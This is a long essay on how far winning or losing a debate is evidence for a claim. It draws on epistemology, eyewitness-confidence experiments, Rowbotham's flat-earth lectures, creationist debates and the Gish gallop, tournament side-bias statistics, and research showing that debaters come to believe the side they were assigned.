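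*Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (Slate Star Codex Abridged, 2019) reprints a modern version of the complaint by Scott Alexander, the blogger who also wrote the account of the COVID-19 debate. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and it seemed so obviously correct that he could hardly bring himself to look for rebuttals. The rebuttals then seemed devastating, as did the replies to them, and this continued for several more rounds.

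Reading other cranks, some of them nearly as gifted, finally freed Alexander. One traced the story of Noah's flood to the loss of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the earth's orbit. The two theories could not both be right, yet each seemed practically proven. He decided that he was gullible about ancient history, and he accepted what professors of archaeology believed.

He reasons that if false arguments in some field convince him as easily as true ones, then being convinced is no evidence, and he should keep his prior, the degree of belief he had before he heard the argument. Someone who gave a theory a 5% chance beforehand should still give it 5%. He goes further when he says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that the other person was right.

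Alexander applies the policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. But he thinks the average uneducated person is right to apply it much more widely, since any politician or swindler could otherwise talk them into anything.

A judge can test herself as he did, by reading good cases for several incompatible answers before she trusts her feeling that one is convincing. If each speech in a debate convinces her in turn, she has already learned that this feeling is unreliable on this subject.

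Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, defends a similar policy for people who already know something. He calls an argument apparently flawless if a person has spent time on it, finds every step compelling and can't expose a flaw. Nobody thinks such arguments always destroy knowledge. People who can't fault Zeno's ancient arguments that nothing moves, or a trick proof that 1 = 0, still know that things move and that 1 is not 0. Fantl argues that people can also keep their knowledge when they face such arguments on controversial questions in ethics, politics, religion and science.

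Fantl argues that on any controversial question, clever people are working on convincing cases for each side, often with methods that a layperson can't evaluate. So even someone who knows the answer should expect there to be an argument against it that she couldn't fault. If she can know the answer while expecting such an argument, then actually meeting one will often make too little difference to destroy her knowledge. He compares her to Sam in *The Lord of the Rings*, who decides to go home when a magic mirror shows trouble there, although he already knew there might well be trouble.

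He bases this on a comparison of two explanations, which he takes from the philosopher Thomas Kelly. Either the belief is wrong, or the believer isn't clever enough to find the flaw in the argument against it. For a well-supported belief, the second is often more likely. This kind of stubbornness comes from modesty about one's own abilities.

It also gives amateurs an odd advantage. Someone with no training in statistics should not be surprised if she can't find the mistake in a statistical argument for psychic powers, so her failure hardly counts against what she knew. A statistician's failure is more surprising, and threatens his belief more. Fantl limits the advantage to amateurs whose knowledge rests on something they can assess competently, and adds that if an amateur had barely enough support to know, one good counterargument may leave her with too little.

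Fantl also has to answer an old puzzle. If I know that Tom stole the book, I know that any evidence to the contrary is misleading, so it seems I may ignore it. Gilbert Harman answers that new evidence can destroy my knowledge, and with it my reason for ignoring the evidence. Fantl accepts this for surprising evidence, but his own claim covers arguments that the believer should have expected to exist.

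Both policies protect false beliefs as well as true ones. Alexander recognizes this, and points out that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. Fantl gives permission only to people who know, and nobody can know a falsehood. But a Holocaust denier who feels certain, and who expects historians to have arguments he can't answer, will give himself the same permission.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath, whom Fantl quotes, raises a related objection that I find my premises more compelling, but my opponent finds hers more compelling. Fantl can reply that one of us may have much better evidence, even if it doesn't seem that way to the other. This may be correct about which of us knows, but neither of us can use it to find out.

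Another of his examples matters more for judged debates. A murderer learns that somebody else's fingerprints are on the weapon and has no idea how they got there. He still knows he is guilty because he remembers the murder. The jury doesn't have his memory, so it should take the fingerprints as evidence of his innocence. An argument that a debater fails to answer can therefore be a good reason for the judge to change her mind, even when it is a poor reason for the debater to change his.

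### When failing to answer is evidence

A debater's failure to answer an objection is evidence against a claim to the extent that the debater would probably have had an answer if the claim were true. If an astronomer defending evolution can't explain how butterflies evolved, that is weak evidence against evolution, because astronomers rarely know this. The same failure by a specialist in insect development who had seen the question beforehand would be much stronger evidence.

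A defender's preparation time can greatly change how much a listener should infer from a failure to answer an objection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener gives a claim a 50% chance of being true before someone raises a serious objection. If the claim is true, an unprepared defender finds a good reply 20% of the time, and a defender who has spent a month on that objection finds one 90% of the time. If the claim is false, they find a reply that sounds just as good 10% and 50% of the time, respectively. Failure to reply should lower the listener's belief to 47% if the defender was unprepared, but to 17% if the defender was prepared. A good reply should raise it to 67% for the unprepared defender and 64% for the prepared one, so preparation hardly changes the effect of a good reply in this example.

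How much a listener can infer from a loss depends on how much the loser prepared, not on how much time was available. Gish's talk was predictable, so Chambliss could have asked a biologist about butterflies beforehand. If he didn't, the audience can infer from his silence that he was unprepared, but they can infer very little about butterflies.

A listener can also think an argument has failed when it has not. Ballantyne, in *The Fog of Debate*, points out that people almost always only sketch their arguments, leaving out steps they could supply if asked. A listener with different background knowledge may mistake an omitted step for a flaw in the argument. People's behaviour also often does not reveal what they think of an argument. A debater who moves on without replying may have no answer, or may think the answer too obvious to state.

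*Epicurus on Losing Arguments* (Open for Debate, 2019) discusses Epicurus's saying that the loser of a philosophical dispute gains more because he learns more. He should at least learn that his view was poorly supported. But people who have built their lives around a view tend to keep it and conclude that they represented it badly.

People who lose a debate and blame how their side was argued are sometimes right, and Aristotle would agree with them whenever their view is true. This excuse can be tested. If a good reply exists, the loser or a better advocate should be able to find it later, with time and help. The longer competent people look without finding one, the weaker the excuse becomes. A reply that merely sounds good proves less, as Alexander learned when every round of rebuttals convinced him.

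### The case for taking arguments seriously

Socrates gives a personal reason for letting arguments change one's mind. In the Perseus translation, he says he would be as glad to be refuted as to refute someone else, and counts being refuted as the greater benefit because it frees him from a false opinion. Someone who never gives way to an argument he can't answer misses that benefit when he is wrong.

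John Stuart Mill argued that anyone who relies on an opinion is entitled to do so only because others have been free to attack it and have failed to refute it. On his argument, if believers would have ignored any successful attack, the opinion's survival is no evidence for it. Fantl sets out this argument but rejects its conclusion.

This is a serious problem for Alexander's policy, because his prior about ancient history comes from archaeologists. Their consensus deserves his trust only if they change their minds in response to good arguments. If they all kept their priors too, he would have no better reason to believe them than to believe Velikovsky. He grants much of this, saying that people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to end up as terrorists or Velikovskians, but that only they can discover that something basic is wrong.

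The reply does not oblige a novice to change sides whenever she can't find a flaw in the opposing argument. It applies most strongly to people trained to evaluate the argument, whom Fantl's defence of amateurs does little to protect anyway. It also applies to an amateur willing to put in the work, as Miller was on the origin of COVID-19. His long study let him check one argument against another, which a judge at a single debate can rarely do.

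## What rehearsal adds to a performance

Unlike the kind of study that changed Peter Miller's mind, practising answers doesn't require learning anything new about the question. To find out what practice adds by itself, an experimenter has to keep the truth fixed and vary only the preparation.

### Briefing a witness

Wells, Ferguson and Lindsay (1981), in *The tractability of eyewitness confidence and its implications for triers of fact*, came close to doing this. They staged a theft in front of 80 people who believed it was real, then showed them a set of photographs that might or might not include the thief. Some witnesses identified the thief, and others identified an innocent person. Someone playing a prosecutor then briefed half of each group and suggested that they rehearse answers to questions they might face under cross-examination.

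Groups of four mock jurors, 152 people in all, watched the cross-examinations of 38 witnesses. Twenty of the witnesses were right and 18 were wrong, and half of the witnesses in each category had been briefed. The briefed witnesses rated themselves as more confident, and jurors who watched them were more likely to vote guilty. Most of the extra confidence came from the witnesses who were wrong, and after the briefing, a witness's confidence was no longer related to accuracy.

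Rehearsal thus raised the skill gap, g, by making briefed witnesses more persuasive. For a juror who goes by confidence, it also reduced the truth advantage, t, because the mistaken witnesses came to sound as confident as the accurate ones. This is probably because they had more confidence to gain. A witness who half guessed at the thief's face has doubts that a prepared answer can hide, while one who remembers it is already fairly sure.

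This experiment was small. Because the jurors saw whole cross-examinations, we also can't tell whether they responded to the confidence itself or to readier, smoother answers. The witnesses were sincere, whereas a debater with an assigned side may not believe what he is saying, and may gain more or less from practice than somebody who does.

Later work supports the idea that confidence loses its value once other people have had a chance to influence it. Wixted and Wells (2017) point out that most witnesses who identify an innocent defendant do so in good faith. The Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find* reports their conclusion that confidence is informative only when the witness first makes the identification, not by the time of the trial. Even early confidence may not be reliable, though. *Using live-action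 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* found that high confidence did not predict accuracy among children and adults who were shown events for different lengths of time.

### Warning the judge

If rehearsed confidence misleads people, an obvious remedy is to warn them that it does, and many people need the warning. In the US survey reported in *What People Believe about How Memory Works*, 37.1% of respondents agreed that one confident eyewitness should be enough to convict someone. All 16 experts who answered the question disagreed.

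In *Effects of Expert Psychological Advice on Human Performance*, Wells, Lindsay and Tousignant (1980) found that a psychologist's advice could greatly reduce jurors' reliance on witnesses' confidence and stop them from believing witnesses too readily. But being more skeptical of every witness doesn't necessarily make jurors better at telling which ones are right.

In *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015) showed 335 mock jurors a 35-minute murder trial in which the eyewitness identification was either weak or strong. Some jurors then heard a standard instruction, and others heard New Jersey's newer one, which explains how memory and police line-ups can go wrong. The odds of a conviction were about 2.5 times as high with the standard instruction. The new instruction did not make jurors any better at telling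 strong identifications from weak ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning cuts convictions from 60% to 30% when the identification is strong and from 40% to 20% when it is weak. With or without the warning, a conviction is 1.5 times as likely when the identification is strong, so it is equally good evidence of a strong identification. The same would happen if someone told the Kutztown audience that Gish had given his talk hundreds of times and they trusted him less as a result. Their lower trust would be an improvement, since people tend to believe a favourite too much when he wins, but it would not help them tell which of his claims were sound.

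### A lecturer learns to answer

Nobody can rerun the Kutztown debate with a better-prepared astronomer, but the Victorian lecturer Samuel Rowbotham faced the same objection before and after he had worked out a reply. Rowbotham toured Britain as "Parallax", arguing that the earth is a flat disc with the north pole at its centre. Schadewald's history of his career, *The Founding Father*, describes a lecture at Burnley in December 1849. Two listeners asked why, if the earth is flat, a departing ship's hull disappears before its masts. Rowbotham had no satisfactory answer and promised one at his second lecture, two days later. He did not appear at that lecture, though the audience had returned to hear his answer.

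He later developed an answer based on perspective. An object becomes invisible, he argued, at about 3,000 times its own height. A hull ten feet high should therefore vanish at nearly six miles and a masthead 30 feet up at about 17, so the hull would disappear first even on a flat sea. This sounds precise and explains the observation, but it also implies that a good telescope should bring the hull back into view, since the hull would only be too small to see. A clergyman in York asked parishioners who had been to sea, and they all said that a telescope does not do this. A ship's officer told him that from the deck he had seen only the masts of another ship. He saw her hull when he climbed the rigging, and only the masts again when he came down.

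Few people in a lecture hall could climb a ship to check Rowbotham's answer. They heard only a hard question and a ready reply with numbers in it. He had other ready replies. When someone objected that sailors had gone round the world, he said that they can also go round Britain, which does not make Britain a sphere. If a persistent questioner got him into difficulty, he told the man to let somebody else have a turn. By the mid-1860s he was famous, though neither the shape of the earth nor the objection about ships had changed since Burnley.

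Rowbotham's opponents often knew more astronomy than he did, but they had not prepared for his version of it. In 1871 the astronomer Richard Proctor gave an example in *The Followers in "Parallax"*, a letter about the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace. Wallace had published an argument against a flat earth that relied on the rising and setting of the sun. Proctor thought the argument conclusive but did not expect it to persuade Rowbotham's followers, because it refuted a different flat-earth theory from the one Rowbotham taught. In Rowbotham's system, the sun never goes below the earth and only seems to set because it moves further away.

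A correspondent of the Leeds Times drew a similar lesson from a visit in 1867. He wrote that Rowbotham had at least shown that "scientific dabblers unused to platform advocacy" could not cope with a clever man who knew his theory and saw his opponents' weak points.

Someone else who heard Rowbotham at Leeds, probably on the same visit, remembered it differently. This listener's 1871 letter in *English Mechanic*, *The Disciples of "Parallax"*, describes a course of three lectures. In the first, Rowbotham said the Astronomer Royal had privately admitted to him that astronomers were in difficulties. He also said the government's surveyors ignored the curvature of the earth. One member of the audience wrote to the Astronomer Royal that evening, and another wrote to the surveyors. The Astronomer Royal replied that the story was untrue and that he had never attended a lecture by "Parallax". The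 surveyors replied that they allowed for the curvature in all their calculations. After the third lecture, someone read both letters aloud in front of Rowbotham.

Both reports could be accurate. Nobody on the platform could match a man who had been answering the same questions for 18 years, but two ordinary listeners could check what he said by post over a few days. Much the same happened at Louth in 1874, according to an account published with a letter by Wallace. Somebody refuted Rowbotham at his second lecture, and he "took alarm" before the third. His opponents did best when they had time between lectures, because they could prepare too.

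Physical tests could also go against Rowbotham. At Northampton, around 1858, he claimed that balls fired straight up from an air-gun would fall back into the barrel, which he took as proof that the earth does not move. A local man named Dyer offered him five shillings for every ball out of twenty that did so. Dyer reported that the balls landed between ten and twenty feet away. Rowbotham still wrote in his book that the balls always came down within a few inches of the gun.

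Most of these stories come from people who thought Rowbotham a fraud, and his own account is no more neutral. His book, in the version on Sacred Texts, reprints a newspaper notice from January 1849 that praises his "great skill". The next notice it reprints is from January 1850, so it leaves out his flight from Burnley in between. Schadewald found a second review of the 1849 lectures in the same newspaper, by a writer who thought them absurd. Years on the platform must have made Rowbotham a better speaker in general, so his later success was not all due to prepared answers. The answer about ships is still good evidence of what rehearsal can do, because hostile witnesses confirm both that he once had no answer and that the one he later gave worked.

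### Errors that take longer to correct than to make

Some of Rowbotham's claims also took a long time to check. To argue that lighthouses are visible from further away than a round earth allows, he listed about 20 examples from a reference book of more than 2,000. The York clergyman, Bresher, went through the book and found that Rowbotham had used nearly every case that helped him. Bresher offered to match each one with a lighthouse that was visible from a shorter distance than it should be. This was a good reply, but preparing it took far longer than reading out the list.

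Scott coined the name "Gish Gallop" for a debating style that exploits this difference. In her example, a creationist needs one sentence to say that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould has admitted that the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. His opponent has to explain that Gould was writing about how fast evolution happens, not whether it happens, and that a scientist's fame does not make him right. Even if she answers this and several other claims, the audience may wonder why she didn't answer the one about polonium halos, which creationists use to argue for a young earth.

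Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false claim takes 30 seconds to state and three minutes to correct. A speaker can make 90 such claims in a 45-minute opening. An opponent with 45 minutes can correct 15, and would need four and a half hours to correct them all. If listeners treat unanswered claims as probably true, they will leave with 75 new false beliefs, however well the opponent uses her time. With rehearsal, the speaker can state each claim more quickly, and an opponent who knows what is coming can cut each correction to a minute.

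Gish himself, however, advised against the gallop. In the training tapes that NCSE summarised, debaters are advised to avoid covering too many topics and to rely on a few powerful examples. A single claim can be enough if it is simple and the correction is technical, as with the butterfly challenge at Kutztown.

The technique also works for people who are right. In *Mapping the Creation-Evolution Debate in Public Life*, a thesis on three of these debates, Hart (2016) finds that Bill Nye used it against Ken Ham in 2014. A long list of unanswered points is therefore weak evidence that the speaker is right, but it isn't evidence that he is wrong.

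### Choosing the ground

Preparation is most useful to a debater who can keep the debate on what he has prepared. One way to do this is to choose the wording of the motion. Hart explains that creationists in the 1970s usually proposed a motion that evolution better explained the scientific evidence about origins. Scientists often accepted this without much thought. They then had to defend several sciences at once, while the creationist only had to raise doubts and did not have to describe his own theory.

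In 1982 Karl Fezer, a biology professor, refused such a motion when creationists wanted him to debate Henry Morris. He proposed debating whether creationism was at least as scientific as evolution and no more religious, but Morris declined and the debate never took place. The next year Gish and Frederick Edwords, who edited the journal Creation/Evolution, negotiated the wording and agreed to debate whether special creation explained the fossil record better than evolution did, which gave Gish a claim of his own to defend.

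The wording of the motion affects what a listener can infer from a win. If the motion is only about evolution, a speaker who raises doubts may win without giving anyone a reason to believe in creation. Gish's tapes encourage audiences to do without such a reason, with the claim that creationist listeners will accept evidence against evolution as evidence for creation.

Definitions can give a similar advantage. The tapes recommend that debaters begin with their own, such as that science can only deal with repeatable events. If the audience accepts this, neither evolution nor creation counts as science, and the opponent has to spend part of her time arguing about what "science" means.

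### Knowing the arguments and losing anyway

On 13 October 1981 Gish debated Russell Doolittle, a biochemist from the University of California, in front of about 5,000 people at a Baptist college in Virginia. The television preacher Jerry Falwell's organisation arranged the debate and recorded it for broadcast. Each man had 18 minutes for his opening. Doolittle spent nearly half of his opening arguing that Gish wanted to bring religion into science classes. Christianity Today adds that he lost track of time while reading aloud from a creationist book about dinosaurs. He had to rush through the slides of his evidence for evolution, and Falwell stopped him before he could finish. "I'm devastated," Doolittle said afterwards.

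Doolittle had been preparing since 1980, with help from a network of people who followed creationism closely and sent him so much material that he joked about needing a full-time secretary. He had also debated Gish before. Earlier opponents of creationists had often failed to prepare. Hart says that the geologist who faced Morris in the first formal campus debate, in 1972, apparently did not prepare at all, and that others later relied on listing the evidence. By Doolittle's own account, Gish said nothing at their debate that he had not already heard. He told his supporters that the difference was that "Gish had his script memorized perfectly."

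Doolittle knew the science and the other side's arguments, but he lost because he had not fitted his own case into 18 minutes. His failure to present evidence counts very little against his theory, because he had the slides with him and ran out of time. Normally, it would be a bad sign for a theory if a well-prepared expert couldn't produce evidence for it.

His admission is better evidence than most reports of who won these debates, because he had no reason to exaggerate his defeat. It is evidence only about the performance, and he described it that way himself.

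### Did studying the opponent reverse the results?

A few months later, Edwords (1982) announced in *Creation-Evolution Debates* that evolution's side was now winning, and gave much of the credit to debaters who had studied creationism. Craig Nelson had read widely in the literature of Gish's institute before he faced Morris at Purdue University, and had asked his biology students to criticise Morris's book. Kenneth Miller was unhappy with how he had handled the supposed human footprints among dinosaur tracks in his first debate with Morris, so he collected more information about them before their second, in Tampa. In Tucson, David Milne put up drawings of a modern bird's forelimb and a small dinosaur's, with a blank sheet between them, and invited Gish to draw an intermediate form that he would accept. Neither Gish nor Morris would do it. Any reasonable drawing would have looked like the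 forelimb of *Archaeopteryx*, a fossil they said was not intermediate.

They also began to share material. In February 1982 Edwords used a set of slides on the ancestors of *Triceratops* in a debate with Gish in Ontario, then gave them to Kenneth Miller and Milne for the Tucson debate ten days later. When Kenneth Miller debated Gish in Tampa in March, he also brought a textbook. Gish said that one of the earlier dinosaurs had no "incipient horns". Kenneth Miller read out a passage from the textbook that used those words, then handed it to him. Gish's fixed script, which had been an advantage against newcomers, also let experienced opponents prepare for him in detail.

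It is hard to know how far to trust Edwords's account. He took part in one of the debates himself, and his evidence that he won is newspaper coverage, mainly an article in a student paper. Every debate on his list went well for evolution, and the list covers the autumn of 1981 but omits Doolittle's defeat. Kenneth Miller's first Tampa debate took place more than three weeks before Doolittle's, which also counts against a simple story in which scientists lost badly and then learned from it.

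The two sides disagreed about what had happened at that first Tampa debate. The newsletter of Gish's institute reported that the debate had strengthened the creationist position in the area. Edwords replied that it had done the opposite, and quoted an assistant at a religious bookshop who said that the creationist "got beat". He added that the school board had since put its creationist curriculum on hold. But a court had ruled against a similar law in Arkansas in the meantime, and Edwords thought this had probably made the biggest difference.

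Larger counts are not much more reliable. After Nye debated Ham, 92% of more than 42,000 respondents to a poll on a Christian website said Nye had won. Anyone could vote, and Hart suspects that Nye's supporters may have stuffed the ballot. Nobody seems to have measured what the audiences believed before and after any of these debates.

By 1994, Scott had seen little sign of a lasting reversal. She accepted that well-prepared scientists sometimes beat creationists, but called such wins "few and far between". The typical loser in her account prepares by reading a lot of creationist literature and writing a lecture on Darwin, then can't understand why people crowd round his opponent afterwards to congratulate him. Sometimes he thinks he did well. Scott partly blamed the audience, which often arrived in church buses after organisers had advertised mainly to believers. She compared the scientist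 to the Harlem Globetrotters' opponents, whose occasional good shots nobody notices.

Scott and Edwords may have been describing different kinds of debaters. Edwords wrote about a few talented debaters who exchanged slides and faced the same opponents repeatedly, and even the creationists' newsletter had called Kenneth Miller the most effective debater Morris had met. Scott wrote about volunteers, and she may have heard more often from those in trouble. If so, study helped people who were already good at debating, and it is not clear how much it would have helped anyone else. Better motions and friendlier audiences may also account for some of the wins.

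These debates are also limited because Gish was defending a false theory against evolution, a true one, in all of them. Even a better record could show only how often he succeeded with a false theory and that this depended on his opponent's preparation, not how often he would have succeeded with a true theory. A listener needs both rates to work out a likelihood ratio. The eyewitness experiment could supply both, because some of its witnesses were right and some were wrong.

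### Shorter turns and narrower questions

Scott's proposed format combines short turns with a single topic. Short turns alone would not help. At the invented rates above, a speaker makes 20 false claims in a ten-minute turn, and the opponent corrects fewer than two of them in a five-minute reply. That is about one in twelve, compared with one in six when both sides have 45 minutes.

The narrow topic could make the difference, because claims about one topic often depend on the same mistake. Gish argued that evolution violates the second law of thermodynamics, by which the total disorder of an isolated system cannot fall. But order can increase in living things as long as disorder increases by more elsewhere. In the National Center for Science Education's *Challenging Creationist Debaters* (2004), Edward Max, who debated Gish seven times, compares Gish's argument to an accountant reporting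 a profit after counting the income and leaving out the expenses. If Gish spent ten minutes on thermodynamics and made 20 claims that all ignored the disorder created elsewhere, one three-minute explanation could answer them all.

Theodore Steegmann, an anthropologist whose proposal Edwords reported in 1982, wanted even narrower topics, such as whether a worldwide flood formed the Grand Canyon in a single year. He thought broad topics let creationists change the subject whenever they were in trouble, or catch scientists out with facts from other fields. C. Loring Brace, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, narrowed the debate without changing the motion. He ignored most of what Gish raised and talked only about human fossils, his speciality, showing slides of passages that Gish had misquoted or misunderstood. Edwords thought this worked well, but it left the rest of Gish's case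 unanswered, which could have hurt Brace with an audience that was counting unanswered points.

Gish's institute refused to use Scott's format, which she takes as a sign that the format would work. The refusal suggests that the institute expected to do worse under those rules. It doesn't show that the rules would help audiences judge more accurately, because a debater would also refuse a format that was unfair to him.

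At their first debate, in 1989, Max challenged Gish to write a technical article on thermodynamics, a test in which speed and stage presence would not have mattered. He showed the audience a letter from Edwords's journal inviting Gish to submit the article. Max repeated the offer before each later debate, but as of 2004 Gish had not accepted it.

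## Competitive debating, where sides are assigned

Gish always argued for creation, so his record can't show how he would have done defending a true theory. Debating tournaments come closer to providing that comparison. Organisers assign each team a side, the same debaters propose some motions and oppose others, and dozens of teams debate the same motion at the same time.

### Two kinds of tournament

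In British Parliamentary debating, the usual international format, each debate has four two-person teams, two for the motion and two against. A random draw decides each team's side and its place in the speaking order (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021, *Self-Persuasion*). Debaters learn the motion 15 minutes before the debate and may not research it. The senior judges who write the motions try to choose ones with reasonable arguments on both sides.

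The judges rank the teams from first to fourth, and a team gets a point for each team it beats, so two teams on the same side are also rivals. The judges also score each speaker. Vancouver Debate's *Speaker Points* gives the usual range as 65 to 90, with 75 for an average speech.

In American policy debate, by contrast, teams research one topic for a whole season. At the National Debate Tournament (2026), the college championship, two teams of two give four nine-minute speeches and four six-minute rebuttals, with three minutes of cross-examination after each nine-minute speech. Each team has ten minutes of preparation time during the debate. Teams have had to be ready to argue both sides since the first championship in 1947.

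The judge must name one side the sole winner. If the decision comes more than two and three quarter hours after the official start, a coin toss replaces it. A coin toss would be a strange way to settle a question of policy, but it is enough for a tournament, which only has to produce a winner.

In both formats, judges are supposed to vote for the team that argued better, even if they are sure its side of the motion is wrong. Judges don't always manage this. *The "dirty slate"* (2005), a Texas Tech University thesis on parliamentary debate, found signs of political bias in both tournament results and surveys. Some policy debates are also decided on grounds other than the merits of the topic, since a team can lose because its proposal falls outside the topic or because it misrepresented a source.

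### One win compared with 64 debates

In competitive debating, a draw assigns the sides and judges try to ignore what they already know about the topic. A single win is therefore some evidence that the team is good, but almost none about the motion. Over many debates on the same motion, strong teams end up on each side about equally often, so differences in skill roughly cancel, leaving the advantage of arguing one side rather than the other.

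WUDC's *Motion Statistics* (2023) gives World Universities Debating Championship results for nine motions, each debated 64 times. The Government is the proposing side. The table shows each side's average points per team and how often an Opposition team finished above a Government team, which can be calculated from those averages.

| Motion (shortened) | Government | Opposition | Opposition team finished higher |
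|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a player out of a World Cup squad | 1.26 | 1.74 | 62% |
| Viewing the quality of art as subjective | 1.63 | 1.37 | 43% |
| A common currency for the Pacific Alliance | 1.31 | 1.69 | 59% |
| Favouring renters over home owners | 1.57 | 1.43 | 46% |
| The rise of data journalism | 1.38 | 1.62 | 56% |
| Removing dominant parties from power | 1.48 | 1.52 | 51% |
| Friendlier ties between Taiwan and China | 1.08 | 1.92 | 71% |
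| Preferring to be immortal | 1.31 | 1.69 | 59% |
| International intellectual property law does more harm than good | 1.55 | 1.45 | 47% |

If the two sides of a motion were equally strong, the last figure would fall between about 42% and 58% in 19 cases out of 20. Four of the nine motions fall outside that range, all in favour of the Opposition. On the Taiwan motion, being in Opposition helped a team about as much as a 155-point Elo lead.

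This is good evidence that the Opposition had the easier task on the Taiwan motion. It is much weaker evidence that friendlier ties would be bad for Taiwan, because the wording of the motion or the politics of the judges may also have helped the Opposition. More debates with the same kinds of judges would not rule this out.

On some motions, a team's place in the speaking order matters more than its side. On the World Cup motion, the Opposition team that spoke earlier averaged 2.22 points and the one that spoke later averaged 1.27. Both teams defended the same position in the same rooms, but the gap between them was about twice the gap between Government and Opposition. Perhaps the earlier team had already used the best arguments.

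Smaller tournaments provide weaker evidence of side bias. WSDC's *Motion Statistics* (2025), from the world championship for schools, shows 19 wins for the Proposition and 10 for the Opposition on a motion about celebrity feuds. If the sides were equally strong, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in seven. UNLV reports that Craig Hennigan and Dillon Brouwer have published a dataset covering 12 years of Lincoln-Douglas, an American college debate format, so that others can study side bias too.

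### How well past results predict wins

If a win mostly measures the team, earlier wins should predict later ones. *Summary for Debaters* tests this with 337 British Parliamentary tournaments from 2020 to 2024. It compares the preliminary-round results of teams that advanced from a knockout debate with those of teams eliminated in the same debate. Total speaker scores predicted who advanced better than team points did, and the difference was far too large to put down to chance. The summary doesn't report how often either measure predicted the outcome correctly, so it doesn't show how reliable speaker scores are.

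Speaker scores probably measure skill better than team points do, because they reflect how well a team spoke as well as whom it beat. Tournaments usually rank teams by points first and use speaker scores to break ties. At seven recent world championships, the lowest-ranked teams on 18 points won only one knockout round between them, while the highest-ranked teams on 17, officially below them, won 11.

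In simulations with unbiased judges and a format like that of the 2024 world championship, a strong team (one that averages 79.5 speaker points) wrongly missed the knockout rounds more than 40% of the time, even after nine debates. A companion study, *Punished for Doing Well*, finds that ranking by team points systematically hurts stronger teams and helps weaker ones. The result of a single debate leaves far more doubt about which teams are good.

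Elo ratings can combine results from many tournaments. Kumar, Goekjian and Coates, in *Introducing Elo Ratings in British Parliamentary Debating*, propose treating each four-team debate as six contests between pairs of teams. In their example, an expert rated 2500 and a beginner rated 1500 form a team rated 2000 and win their debate. Each speaker gains about 26 points for beating a team rated 2250, but only about 3 for beating a team of novices rated 1600. A favourite's win hardly changes its rating because the win was expected, and it should hardly change a judge's belief for the same reason.

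*Summary for Debaters* finds that teams who speak English as a second or foreign language get about the speaker scores that their team points would predict. But the same judges award both the points and the scores. If judges undervalued these teams in both, the comparison wouldn't reveal it, so we can't use it to measure how much a debater's first language affects the chance of winning.

Good data on the effect of preparation seem to be missing. An organiser could give half the rooms 15 minutes to prepare and the rest an hour, or record which teams had seen the opposing case beforehand, but no study of either kind seems to have been published. The history of the American championship offers only indirect evidence. According to the National Debate Tournament's *NDT Book 2020* (2020), schools that had won before took eight of the ten titles from 2010 to 2019, with Northwestern reaching its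 fifteenth. Topics change and teams argue both sides, so these schools can't owe their success to holding true positions. They may owe it to coaching, research, recruitment or money, but the list of winners doesn't show which. They can also be beaten, since Rutgers-Newark won in 2017 after starting its programme only in 2008.

### Debaters come to believe the side they drew

Schwardmann and colleagues tested whether debaters who have just learned which side to defend treat it as a game. They studied 473 debaters from 58 countries, at two tournaments held in person in 2019 and two held online in 2020 and 2021. The debaters answered 4,854 surveys about 19 motions. They filled in one survey before they knew any of the motions, another after the 15 minutes of preparation for each debate, and a third straight after the debate, before they heard the result. A random draw assigned the sides, so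 any consistent difference between debaters on opposite sides must have come from the assignment.

One set of questions asked how likely certain facts were. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, debaters gave the probability that more than 35% of UK respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. That fact would help the Proposition. To encourage honest answers, the researchers offered a cash prize, with a chance of winning of

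1 − (R − r)²

where r is the debater's stated probability and R is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A debater has the best chance of the prize by stating exactly what they believe.

The researchers also asked debaters how likely the Proposition was to win at least half of the other debates on the same motion. Because the question excluded the debater's own room, the answer measured confidence in the case rather than in their own ability. Debaters also divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, choosing from nine possible splits.

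Before the surveys about each motion, the two groups had the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, Proposition debaters rated facts that helped the Proposition about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than Opposition debaters did. They were also about 6 points more confident that the Proposition would win elsewhere. Donations differed by only a tenth of a step, which could easily have been chance.

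These differences remained after an hour of hearing the other side. The gap in factual beliefs was still 5 points, and the gap in donations was now a statistically significant fifth of a step. The American Economic Association's *Digging into an argument* (2022) describes the confidence gap as widening from 6 points to 8. But the researchers measured confidence after the debate only at the online tournaments, where the gap had been 7 points beforehand, so the increase was about 1 point. None of the three gaps changed significantly during the debate.

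This happened even though the debaters were listening. At the online tournaments, the number of arguments they could list for the opposing side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. Differences in factual belief between debaters of different politics also shrank, from 4.6 points to 1.4. The hour of argument seems to have reduced the disagreements people brought with them, but not the disagreement between the sides they were assigned to defend. When the researchers repeated their factual questions on the second day of the online tournaments, the effect was still 80% as large as just after the debates.

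Debaters with less experience than the median showed a 10-point gap in factual beliefs, compared with about 4 points for the others, but the two groups were equally biased in their confidence. Raising the prize from 5 euros to 50 made no clear difference. The judges, most of them experienced debaters, expected the bias and overestimated it for factual beliefs, so debaters can show this bias even when people around them know about it.

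These shifts arose partly because debaters looked harder for arguments on their own side, and found almost one more for it than for the other. This accounts for about 44% of the shift in confidence but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs. There is weak evidence that debaters whose earlier beliefs matched their assigned side got slightly higher speaker scores. If the effect is real, believing their own case helps debaters win, as it did for the AI models in the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues.

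These effects are modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation for beliefs and for confidence. Averaged over all three measures, they are roughly a fifth of the size found in laboratory studies. But they appeared after only 15 minutes, in people who knew their sides had been assigned by a draw. The experiments don't show how far beliefs would move in a lawyer or campaigner who prepares for months and may never have to argue the opposite side.

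The debaters' beliefs about these facts were poor evidence to begin with. Someone who answered 50% to every question would have had a 75% chance of winning the prize. The online debaters' answers gave them only about a 65% chance on average, and the judges, who had no side to defend, averaged 69%.

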